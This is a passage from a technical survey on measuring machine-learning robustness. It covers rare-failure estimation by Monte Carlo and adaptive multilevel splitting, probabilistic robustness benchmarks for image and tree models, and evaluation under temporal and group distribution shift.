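Formal verification, an older approach, determines only whether any input in a given region breaks the requirement. Webb and colleagues object that this is of little use for, say, a network that classifies objects in front of a self-driving car, because some input will almost certainly fool it and the manufacturer needs to know how common such inputs are. Proofs also take a lot of computation. The problem is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, so the running time probably grows quickly with the size of the network.

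### Counting failures

Plain Monte Carlo draws $n$ noisy inputs, runs the model on each, and divides the number of failures $k$ by $n$. The estimate is unbiased. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, give its relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true probability $p$, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

A relative error of 10% therefore takes about $100/p$ draws, or 100 million if the model fails once in a million times.

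The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range for the failure probability $p$, based on the number of failures $k$ in the random draws. Its upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the value at which $k$ or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Three failures in 10,000 draws give an interval from about 0.006% to 0.088%. The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time however small $p$ is, which the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" does not guarantee.

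When no failure occurs, the normal-approximation interval has zero width, but an exact calculation still gives a usable bound. If the true failure probability is $p$, then $n$ independent draws produce no failures with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is about $3/n$. So 3,000 draws without a failure support a claim that the probability is below 0.1%, and a claim that it is below one in a million requires about three million.

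Both results assume independent draws from the distribution in question. A million noisy copies of one patient's record provide no information about the next patient, and 1,000 copies for each of 100 patients still sample only 100 patients.

### Adaptive multi-level splitting

Rare failures need a cheaper method. Webb and colleagues adapted one from the statistics of rare events, which divides a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. With levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$,

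$$P(s(X) \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(X) \ge L_k \mid s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

A probability of one in a million becomes six factors of one in ten, and a moderate sample can estimate each factor. The algorithm chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the noise distribution and compute the score $s$ of each.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top fraction $\rho$ of the samples reach. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this is the 1,000th highest score. If it is above zero, use zero instead. The share of samples at or above the level estimates one factor of the product.
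3. Discard every sample below the level, then draw $N$ new ones with replacement from the survivors. Most of these are duplicates.
4. Move each copy with $M$ Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step proposes a small random change to the input and rejects it if the score would fall below the level. Otherwise, the probability of accepting it depends on how likely the new input is under the noise distribution compared with the old one. With uniform noise and symmetric proposals, every proposal that stays inside the allowed region and above the level succeeds.
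5. Go back to step 2 with the new samples, and stop when the level reaches zero. The product of the shares is the estimate.

Step 4 spreads the copies over the region above the level, in roughly the proportions that the noise would produce there. If proposals fail too often, the copies barely move, so Webb and colleagues halve a copy's step size when fewer than 23.4% of its proposals succeed and increase it by 2% when more do. The samples that survive to the end are examples of failure, which developers can inspect.

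If the model cannot break the requirement at all, the level never reaches zero and the loop never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm and report zero once the running product, which can only shrink, falls below a threshold $P_{\min}$. This result does not prove that the model cannot fail, because the moves may have missed a small, isolated region of failures. In that case, the true probability could even exceed $P_{\min}$. A positive result does show that failures exist, because the algorithm has found at least one.

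### The collision-detection experiment

Webb and colleagues checked the method against known answers, using a network small enough for formal verification. The network has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had shown that, of the 500 properties that come with the dataset, 172 each have at least one input that violates them and the other 328 have none.

With $N = 10^4$, $M = 1000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, splitting found violations for all 172 violable properties and returned zero for the other 328. Plain Monte Carlo with $10^{10}$ samples also returned zero for those 328, but it found no violations for eight of the 172. By the $3/n$ rule, each of those eight probably has a violation probability below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. The two methods' estimates agreed for the more common violations, where Monte Carlo is reliable. A typical splitting run took about three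 seconds, and a Monte Carlo run took about three minutes.

The method also worked on larger networks. For a DenseNet image classifier with about two million parameters, each splitting estimate took five to fifteen minutes, while Monte Carlo with five million samples took about an hour. The results matched wherever failures were common enough for Monte Carlo to find. Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier during training meant to make it provably robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its robustness to perturbations of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The formal method that came with the training could not have detected this because it ran out of memory for perturbations that large.

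Calculation can sometimes replace sampling. *BaB-prob* (2025) determines whether a network keeps a required margin under Gaussian noise with at least a stated probability. It does this by splitting the problem into cases according to whether the input to a unit is positive or negative. Its main experiments required a probability of 95%, so they provide little evidence about very rare failures.

### What splitting costs

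Each round except the last needs $N \times M$ model evaluations to move the copies, and the number of rounds is $K = \log p / \log \rho$. If every round could draw independent samples, the squared relative error would be about $K(1-\rho)/(\rho N)$. The table applies this to the settings from the collision experiment.

| Violation probability | Evaluations, splitting | Relative error, ideal sampling | Evaluations, Monte Carlo at 10% error |
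|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^7$ | 6% | $10^6$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^7$ | 7% | $10^8$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | $1.1 \times 10^8$ | 10% | $10^{14}$ |

The computation needed for plain Monte Carlo grows with $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of failure, while the computation needed for splitting grows with the logarithm of $1/p$. Plain Monte Carlo needs much less computation than splitting when $p$ is one in ten thousand, but twice as much at one in a million and about a million times as much at $10^{-12}$.

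These settings are fairly conservative. In the collision experiment, reducing $M$ from 1,000 to 100 made little difference at $\rho = 0.1$, and using the smaller value would move the break-even point to more common failures. Images with more pixels needed a larger $M$, however. Bréhier and colleagues proved that replacing only the lowest-scoring sample in each round is optimal under ideal sampling. But with 10,000 samples and a probability of $10^{-6}$, this takes about 138,000 sequential rounds, which makes poor use of parallel hardware.

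Errors are larger in practice than in the ideal case because moved copies still resemble their parents. It is hard to say how much larger. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), which notes that engineers call the same method subset simulation, found very few theoretical results outside the ideal case. Repeated runs help check how much the estimates vary, but all of them could miss the same region of failures.

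### Why tree ensembles are harder

*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier et al., 2015) also makes the "crucial" assumption that the score has a continuous distribution, at least below the failure level, so that no two samples have the same score. A network with continuous inputs usually satisfies this assumption, since a small change in the input changes the score slightly, but a tree ensemble does not, because its score is piecewise constant and takes only finitely many values.

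Suppose noise around one record gives a boosted-tree model a score of −2 in 97% of cases, −1 in 2.99% and +1 in 0.01%. The cutoff for the top 10% of samples is −2, so the algorithm sets the level there. Every sample is at or above that level, so the estimated factor is 1 and the algorithm discards nothing. Each later round is the same, and because the running product stays at 1, the stopping threshold never ends the run.

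*Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) derives three estimators that remain unbiased when scores tie. One keeps only samples strictly above the level, so the algorithm in the example no longer gets stuck. Another breaks ties with an independent random number and is as precise as in the continuous case. These corrections don't make failures easier to find, however. On a flat stretch, every input has the same score, so the algorithm cannot select the ones closer to failure, and the copies move at random until one happens to cross a threshold. If the chance of that is one in a million, splitting has little advantage over plain Monte Carlo. Networks with rounded or categorical inputs can have the same problem.

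Some failures, such as users tricking a language model into breaking its safety policy, have no natural score, so *SCARCE* (2026) learns one from data. A learned score might also guide the search across regions where a tree ensemble's output is constant.

Plain Monte Carlo is the obvious choice for estimating moderately rare failures in trees, because trees take little compute to run. Their output is piecewise constant, which makes multilevel splitting ineffective but can allow the probability of very rare failures to be calculated exactly. For example, suppose a model calls a patient high-risk only if glucose exceeds 7 and blood pressure exceeds 140. The patient's readings are 6.8 and 138, with independent Gaussian errors whose standard deviations are 0.2 and 4. Glucose crosses its threshold with probability 15.9% and blood pressure with probability 30.9%. Because the errors are independent,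 these probabilities can be multiplied, so noise makes the patient high-risk 4.9% of the time.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, extended this calculation to hundreds of stumps (trees with a single split). They group the stumps by feature, so the groups' outputs are independent when the noise is independent across features. They compute the probability of every possible output for each group, then add the groups one at a time, tracking the distribution of the total. To limit the number of possible totals, they round each leaf value to a grid of typically 100 values. The result is exact for the rounded model. With more than 500 stumps, about 2,000 images took 1.2 seconds in total, whereas the sampling methods this method replaces typically need 100,000 draws per image. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly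 Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) has a similar recursion for a single deeper tree with yes-or-no inputs, provided the tree uses each input at most once.

Trees in ordinary boosted ensembles have several splits each and share features, so their outputs are not independent and these shortcuts fail. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, instead count regions of the input space. The trees' thresholds divide that space into finitely many boxes with constant output, and the program estimates how many are sensitive, meaning that a change in chosen features can shift the output by more than a set margin. The estimate comes with guaranteed error and confidence levels. They tested the program on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Each sensitive box counts once, however likely noise is to land in it, so the result is not a violation probability.

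Formal verification can at least show that the probability of failure is zero when noise stays within a fixed limit. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) checked whether any change of up to 5% in the inputs could alter predictions about vehicle collisions. In that test, gradient-boosted models became less robust as they gained trees, while random forests became slightly more robust.

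### A bound on squared error

For regression, the natural requirement often concerns the size of the error. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to the numeric features, scaled by each feature's standard deviation, and leave categorical features alone. Their measure is the smallest $\theta$ for which

$$P\big(\mathrm{MSE}_\varepsilon \le \theta\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

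where $\mathrm{MSE}_\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error on the noisy test set. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\theta$ is the 95th percentile of that error, which they estimate by Monte Carlo. It is an estimated bound and not a proven one. The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for boosted trees too.

This bound applies to the average error over a whole test set. With independent noise on 1,000 images, unusually high and low errors largely cancel, so the 95th percentile of the average lies close to the ordinary mean. The bound therefore provides almost no information about the worst error for any single case. To assess single cases, a tester can define a property function with an error limit and estimate the probability that the error exceeds that limit.

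Levene and Harris plot the ratio of $\theta$ to the error on clean data against the noise level. They fit an S-shaped curve to the points and rank five datasets by an index that compares the curves. The second column of the table gives the noise level, in standard deviations, at which the bound reaches twice the clean error.

| Dataset | Noise level for double the error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
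| US cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | above 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The model of cancer deaths ranks first on the index, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than that of the other four. This happens because the index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes the difference in how far the errors rise. The fitted curve for cancer deaths levels off at 242 times the clean error, and the one for heart disease at about twice the clean error. The doubling point is more useful to anyone affected by the errors. The two regression datasets have only 31 points each, and Levene and Harris tested those models on the data used to train them, which probably makes the clean error too low and the ratios too high.

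### PRBench

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 image classifiers, trained in 13 ways on seven datasets. It reports two measures based on probabilistic robustness, the probability that a model classifies an image correctly under random noise. This equals one minus the violation probability when the requirement is a correct answer. The first measure is the average probability over all images that the model classifies correctly without noise. The second is the share of those images for which the probability exceeds a threshold.

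The two measures can give quite different impressions. A ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 97.6% of its correct answers under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel. That average could mean that every image fails in 2.4% of draws, or that 2.4% of images always fail. By the second measure, about one image in ten failed in more than 1% of draws.

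Zhang and colleagues found that training on worst-case perturbations protects against random noise better than training on random noise does. This conclusion depends on excluding images that the model misclassifies without noise. Worst-case training lowers accuracy on clean images, and multiplying clean accuracy by the average robustness accounts for that loss. The product is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both with and without noise. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise, with PGD as the worst-case training method.

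| Training | Clean accuracy | Right answers kept, noise 0.08 | Right overall, noise 0.03 | Right overall, noise 0.08 | Right overall, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 76.2% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 96.2% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Worst-case (PGD) | 83.8% | 97.9% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

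At a noise level of 0.08, PGD training preserves the largest share of a model's correct answers, but training on Gaussian noise gives higher accuracy. That lead almost disappears at 0.12. At 0.03, even ordinary training is nine percentage points more accurate than PGD training. PGD training is still much better if someone might attack the model. Against AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, it kept 46% accuracy, while the models trained on random noise fell to about zero.

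### If the noise distribution is wrong

All of these probabilities depend on the noise distribution that the tester assumes, and rare failures depend on its tail, where data are scarcest. Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 6.0, the threshold is 7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A false crossing then requires an error of at least five standard deviations. The probability of this is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ under Gaussian noise and about $4 \times 10^{-4}$, or 1,500 times higher, under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails for the same standard deviation. Under uniform noise it is zero. Splitting may estimate the Gaussian figure to within 10%, but that precision is of little use if the shape of the tail is unknown.

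PRBench shows smaller differences between noise types for more common failures. At a noise level of 0.08, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 76% of its right answers under uniform noise, 62% under Gaussian noise and 61% under Laplace noise. The choice of noise mattered much less for the PGD model, which kept between 96.6% and 97.9%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, try to remove the need to choose. They define robustness at an input $x$ with label $y$ as the lowest value over a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of noise distributions:

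$$\inf_{\omega \in \mathcal{P}} \; P_{\varepsilon \sim \omega}\big(h(x + \varepsilon) = y\big),$$

where $h$ is the classifier and no noise may exceed a fixed size. The result cannot be higher than the robustness under any single distribution in the set, or lower than robustness to a worst-case attack of the same size. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the minimum equals the worst case.

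Nobody can search every distribution, so Wang and colleagues search among mixtures of a few Gaussians. They train a small network to set the mixture's parameters so that the classifier fails as often as possible. They then draw noise from the trained mixture and count failures on test images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that a ResNet-18 kept on CIFAR-10, for three limits on the change per pixel.

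| Noise | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Learned, same for every image | 97.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 |
| Learned, depends on the label | 95.6 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.7 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.8 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| Worst case found by an attack | 34.9 | 6.3 | 0.05 |

At the largest noise limit, uniform noise makes 2.7% of correct predictions wrong, while the most harmful learned noise makes 35% wrong. The choice of noise can also change which model looks more robust. ResNet-18 looks more robust than the deeper ResNet-50 under uniform noise at that limit (97.2% against 94.9%), but less robust under learned noise that depends on both image and label (76.3% against 86.8%).

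Wang and colleagues' estimator is conservative, as they say, compared with the usual uniform or Gaussian noise, but it is not a safe lower bound on robustness. It searches only some of the allowed distributions, so it can miss the worst one and report robustness that is too high. This happened in their own experiments. At 16/255, the estimate is 64.9% for noise that depends on the label alone and 76.3% for noise that may depend on both label and image. The second kind of noise includes the first, so its true minimum cannot be higher, and the search missed that minimum by at least 11 percentage points. For ResNet-50, using image features from ResNet-18 to steer the noise lowered the estimate from 86.8% to 80.1%, so the original figure was at least six points too high.

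The objection still partly holds, because the tester no longer has to pick one distribution but must still pick a maximum noise size, and that choice matters a lot in the table. The learned noise is also a strange model of a faulty instrument, since the search shapes it to make one particular classifier fail. It is a good warning that uniform noise may greatly understate the failure rate, but it probably overstates the rate in use in most settings. The exception is settings with attackers, where Webb and colleagues themselves advise against relying on a violation probability.

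Measurements of the real noise are better evidence where an operator can get them. Ten thousand repeated readings of a reference sample give a good idea of errors that occur once in a thousand readings, but almost no information about errors that occur once in a million. Estimating a violation probability of $10^{-6}$ that depends on these rarer errors therefore still requires an assumption about the tail of the noise distribution.

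## How is robustness to naturally occurring shifts measured?

A tester can run the model on real data from a later year or another hospital instead of guessing at the shifted distribution. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered them to test robustness. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings and found that robustness to synthetic shifts, including the corruptions in ImageNet-C, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, so a good corruption score can't replace a test on real shifted data.

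### Test sets from another time or another group

A random split assigns each row of a dataset to training or testing by chance. Both parts then have the same distribution, so the test score only estimates ID performance, as Yu and colleagues point out. For example, if a hospital randomly splits its records from 2019 to 2025, the training data include patients from 2025 and reflect any new instrument or treatment introduced that year. The test score therefore doesn't measure how well a model trained on data through 2025 will predict outcomes in 2026. A random split can also put visits by the same patient in both the training and test data, and the model can then score well just by recognizing the patient.

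A temporal split trains on the oldest records, uses later ones to choose settings, and tests on the most recent. A grouped split holds out whole hospitals, regions or customers. If group $d$ has distribution $P_d$ and makes up a share $q_d$ of the data, the overall distribution is

$$P = \sum_d q_d P_d.$$

In domain generalization, the test groups do not appear in the training data. In subpopulation shift, the training data includes every test group, but the proportions differ.

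WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, was the early template for grouped tests. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of its tasks. In iWildCam-WILDS, a model identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras at locations absent from the training data. In Camelyon17-WILDS, it detects tumours in tissue from a hospital that is also absent from the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. FMoW-WILDS combines shifts in time and place. The model is trained on satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, then scored on its accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 in the region where it does worst.

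Tabular data can also be split by both time and group. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) divides the data by time, then divides the later periods into familiar and unfamiliar conditions. When an ordinary network forecast temperature, its mean absolute error rose from 1.35 degrees in familiar climate types to 1.74 in unfamiliar ones. When the task was to predict the power use of real cargo ships, the error rose from 996 kilowatts at familiar wind speeds to 1,577 at unfamiliar ones. In the validation period, however, the same kind of network had a lower error in unfamiliar winds than in familiar ones (628 against 1,002 kilowatts), probably because some conditions are easier to predict. A result from one held-out group may therefore be a poor predictor of the result for another, and can even have the wrong sign.

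### TabReD and the effect of a random split

Many public tabular datasets can't be split by time because they lack timestamps. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, reviewed 100 datasets from existing tabular benchmarks. After excluding those with other defects, they found 53 that might drift over time, of which only 15 had timestamps. Their own benchmark has eight industrial datasets, covering subjects such as house prices, loan defaults and delivery times, all split by time.

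To compare time-based with random splitting, Rubachev and colleagues made three splits of each kind for every dataset, keeping the numbers of training, validation and test rows the same. They trained four models: XGBoost, a plain neural network, a network with a richer encoding of numbers (MLP-PLR), and TabR, which looks up similar training examples before it predicts. XGBoost's lead over the networks was smaller on the time-based test sets for six of the eight datasets. TabR beat the plain network on cooking times and insurance sales with random splits, but was slightly behind on both in the main time-based comparison. The researchers suggest that looking up old examples works less well when the data drift. They also suggest that XGBoost may benefit from time-related leakage in random splits, although it was still among the best models in the time-based comparison.

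*TabReD* also reports that scores varied more between training runs under temporal splits, particularly for house prices, delivery times and shopping offers. The variation depends heavily on the model. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), the error on house prices has a standard deviation of 0.0004 for XGBoost and 0.0709 for a network called SNN, so a single run of SNN is not a reliable measure of its performance under drift.

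To measure a model's shift gap, a tester should hold back a random part of the training period as well as the later period, and test the same trained model on both. Comparing scores from a random split and a temporal split measures the gap only approximately, because the two models learned from different rows.

### Why the shift gap confounds robustness with accuracy

The shift gap, ID performance minus OOD performance, can be a misleading measure of robustness because it depends on how accurate the model was before the shift. Model B, for instance, lost less accuracy to noise than model A but was still less accurate on the noisy records.

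The bias can also favour accurate models. On many datasets, ID and OOD accuracy lie close to a straight line across models once both are on the logit scale, where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Take a hypothetical dataset with the line

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{OOD}) = 0.9 \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ID}) - 0.8.$$

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy on the line | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39.3% | 20.7 |
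| 80% | 61.0% | 19.0 |
| 90% | 76.5% | 13.5 |
| 95% | 86.4% | 8.6 |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 |

Every model in this table performs exactly as its ID accuracy predicts, but the gaps range from 2 to 21 points. A developer who raised ID accuracy from 80% to 95% by any means could report that the gap had more than halved.

Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the line's prediction. Write $\beta(x)$ for the OOD accuracy that the line predicts at ID accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

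$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big).$$

Here are two more hypothetical models, tested on the dataset with the line above.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| OOD accuracy | 78% | 64% |
| Shift gap | 12 points | 16 points |
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 76.5% | 61.0% |
| Effective robustness | +1.5 points | +3.0 points |

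Model D has higher effective robustness, but it is 14 points less accurate on the shifted data and has the larger gap, so model C is the better one to use. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method improves robustness beyond raising accuracy in general.

A method can have positive effective robustness and still make a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in a model's OOD accuracy when the method is applied. They tested both measures on video by scoring each classifier on its worst frame near a chosen one. On one video dataset, models trained against adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 design, so the training had lowered accuracy on the shifted frames. The models were still above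 the line because their ID accuracy had also fallen, which lowered their predicted OOD accuracy.

Few methods did well on both measures. Among the more accurate models, the main ones above the line were trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set contains, and even they gained only 1 to 2 points on a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set. More data did not always help, as one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

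### How straight is the accuracy line?

Miller and colleagues tested how widely the line holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. They converted each accuracy $a$ to the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This scale behaves much like the logit scale. The table gives the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains.

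| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes but images from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
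| iWildCam-WILDS, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or using 1% to 80% of the training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

A simple model of the data shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs of each class scatter around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in all $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and its accuracy is $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\beta$ is now just a number,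 and let it change $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the weights and a random direction. In $d$ dimensions it is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it is close to zero when there are thousands of inputs. All linear classifiers then lie close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, however they were trained.

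The formula also shows how models can deviate from the line. If the shift changes the features on which some classifiers depend, $\Delta$ is no longer random relative to $\theta$, and the last term can be large. Pretraining on data that contain information about the shift has a similar effect and can put a model above the line. The derivation also assumes that the shift does not change the shape of the scatter. When Miller and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 by replacing ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that had the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

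### TableShift: fifteen tasks and nineteen methods

Gardner and colleagues looked for the same line in tabular data. They compared 19 methods on TableShift, a set of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a held-out group. Four methods were ordinary baselines (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a plain neural network), five were networks designed for tabular data, and the rest were meant to help with shift. They tuned each method over 100 trials using only ID validation accuracy. The table shows the shift gap of whichever of XGBoost and LightGBM had the higher validation accuracy.

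| Prediction | Variable that defines the held-out group | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Low degree completion at a college | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Insurance type | 6.3 |
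| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Admission source | 5.9 |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Hypertension | Body-mass category | 4.4 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | Insurance type | 3.4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | Education level | 1.3 |
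| Income | Region | 1.3 |

These gaps are not typical, because Gardner and colleagues only accepted tasks on which strong baselines showed a statistically significant gap. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the grouping variable. All three regional splits produced gaps of less than 3 points. The credit task splits borrowers by a risk estimate, which should be closely related to whether they repay, so label frequencies almost certainly differ between the groups.

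Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 ($R^2$ of about 0.66). When Gardner and colleagues added the change in the label distribution as a second predictor, $R^2$ rose to 0.993 (the text of the paper also gives 0.996). This close fit does not by itself show that a developer can predict almost exactly how each model will do after a shift.

Most of that fit probably comes from differences between tasks, though. Let $a_{tm}$ be the OOD accuracy of model $m$ on task $t$, $\bar a_t$ the average for the task, $M_t$ the number of models tested on it, and $\bar a$ the overall average. The total variation is the sum of two parts:

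$$\sum_{t,m}(a_{tm}-\bar a)^2 = \sum_t M_t(\bar a_t-\bar a)^2 + \sum_{t,m}(a_{tm}-\bar a_t)^2.$$

The first part is variation between tasks, and the second is variation between models on the same task. Suppose task averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, and models on the same task have a standard deviation of 1 point. The first part then accounts for 144/145, or 99.3%, of the total variance. A regression that predicted every task's average perfectly, but had no information about which model was better, would reach an $R^2$ of 0.993. These standard deviations are invented, but they are plausible given that the gaps alone range from 1 to 34 points.

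The second predictor, the change in label frequencies, has the same value for every model on a task, so it cannot explain why one model does better than another on that task. It also depends heavily on a few tasks, since the four with the largest label shift are the first four in the table. The correlation of about 0.7 between label shift and the size of the gap would rest on at most 15 independent cases, however many models there are.

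A better test for someone choosing a model is to subtract each task's average first, or to fit a separate line for each task. Gardner and colleagues do something close to this by averaging each method's results over the ten tasks with several training groups. The baselines and the networks for tables form one line, and the methods meant to help with shift form a parallel line at lower ID accuracy. These methods narrowed the gap mainly by losing ID accuracy, so they would have positive effective robustness without doing any better on the held-out groups. TableShift is therefore good evidence that a task's difficulty carries over to new groups and that changes in label frequencies go with large drops, but its headline $R^2$ is weak evidence for choosing between models.

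### Are larger models more robust, or just more accurate?

The generated snow, fog and painting styles of CNS-Bench allow a similar question about model size. Dünkel and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally lost less accuracy, but larger classifiers also start with higher ID accuracy. They therefore computed a partial correlation, which is the correlation between size and OOD accuracy after removing the part of each that a linear fit on ID accuracy explains. With $s$ for size, $o$ for OOD accuracy and $i$ for ID accuracy, it is

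$$\rho_{so\cdot i} = \frac{\rho_{so} - \rho_{si}\,\rho_{oi}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{si}^2)(1-\rho_{oi}^2)}}.$$

For DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, the result was −0.358. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that larger models get better results because of their higher ID accuracy, not their extra parameters. Taken literally, the negative sign means that the larger of two equally accurate models would do slightly worse under shift.

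The negative sign is somewhat uncertain because the family has only five sizes, and accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set rises with each, from 81.3% to 85.1%. The correlation between parameter count and that accuracy is 0.82, so little variation in size remains once accuracy is fixed. The result is decent evidence against a separate benefit of size in this family, but weaker evidence that size does harm.

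The same adjustment reverses the ranking of two models. The base version of DeiT3 looks more robust than ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, because it has a lower relative corruption error, which measures the loss of accuracy (0.610 against 0.686). After Dünkel and colleagues subtract the trend with ID accuracy, ConvNeXt ranks as more robust. Both models were 79% accurate at the strongest level of the shifts, and DeiT3 had lost less only because it started from 91% on the unshifted generated images, while ConvNeXt started from 93%.

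This work from 2025 confirms that ID and OOD accuracy tend to rise together, but no single line describes the relationship for every shift. Among 16 classifiers, the slope ranged from about 0.5 to 2.5 depending on the shift and its strength. An improvement in ID accuracy that nearly carries over to light snow may therefore yield a much larger or smaller improvement under another shift.

### Datasets and subsets that break the line

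On some datasets, no line usefully relates ID accuracy to OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17-WILDS, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy whose accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%, so a hospital could not rely on ID accuracy to choose among them. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) only reduced it.

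ID and OOD performance can also be inversely correlated, as Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found on several real-world datasets. This can happen when models learn a spurious correlation, a pattern that improves predictions on the training distribution but worsens them elsewhere. For example, a classifier may learn to recognize bobcats partly from daylight in the scene. Relying more on daylight then improves its performance at the original camera sites but worsens it on infrared photographs taken at night.

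A positive line for a whole dataset does not rule this out for part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such parts. They first train hundreds or thousands of models and record which OOD examples each one classifies correctly. Every example $j$ then gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimize

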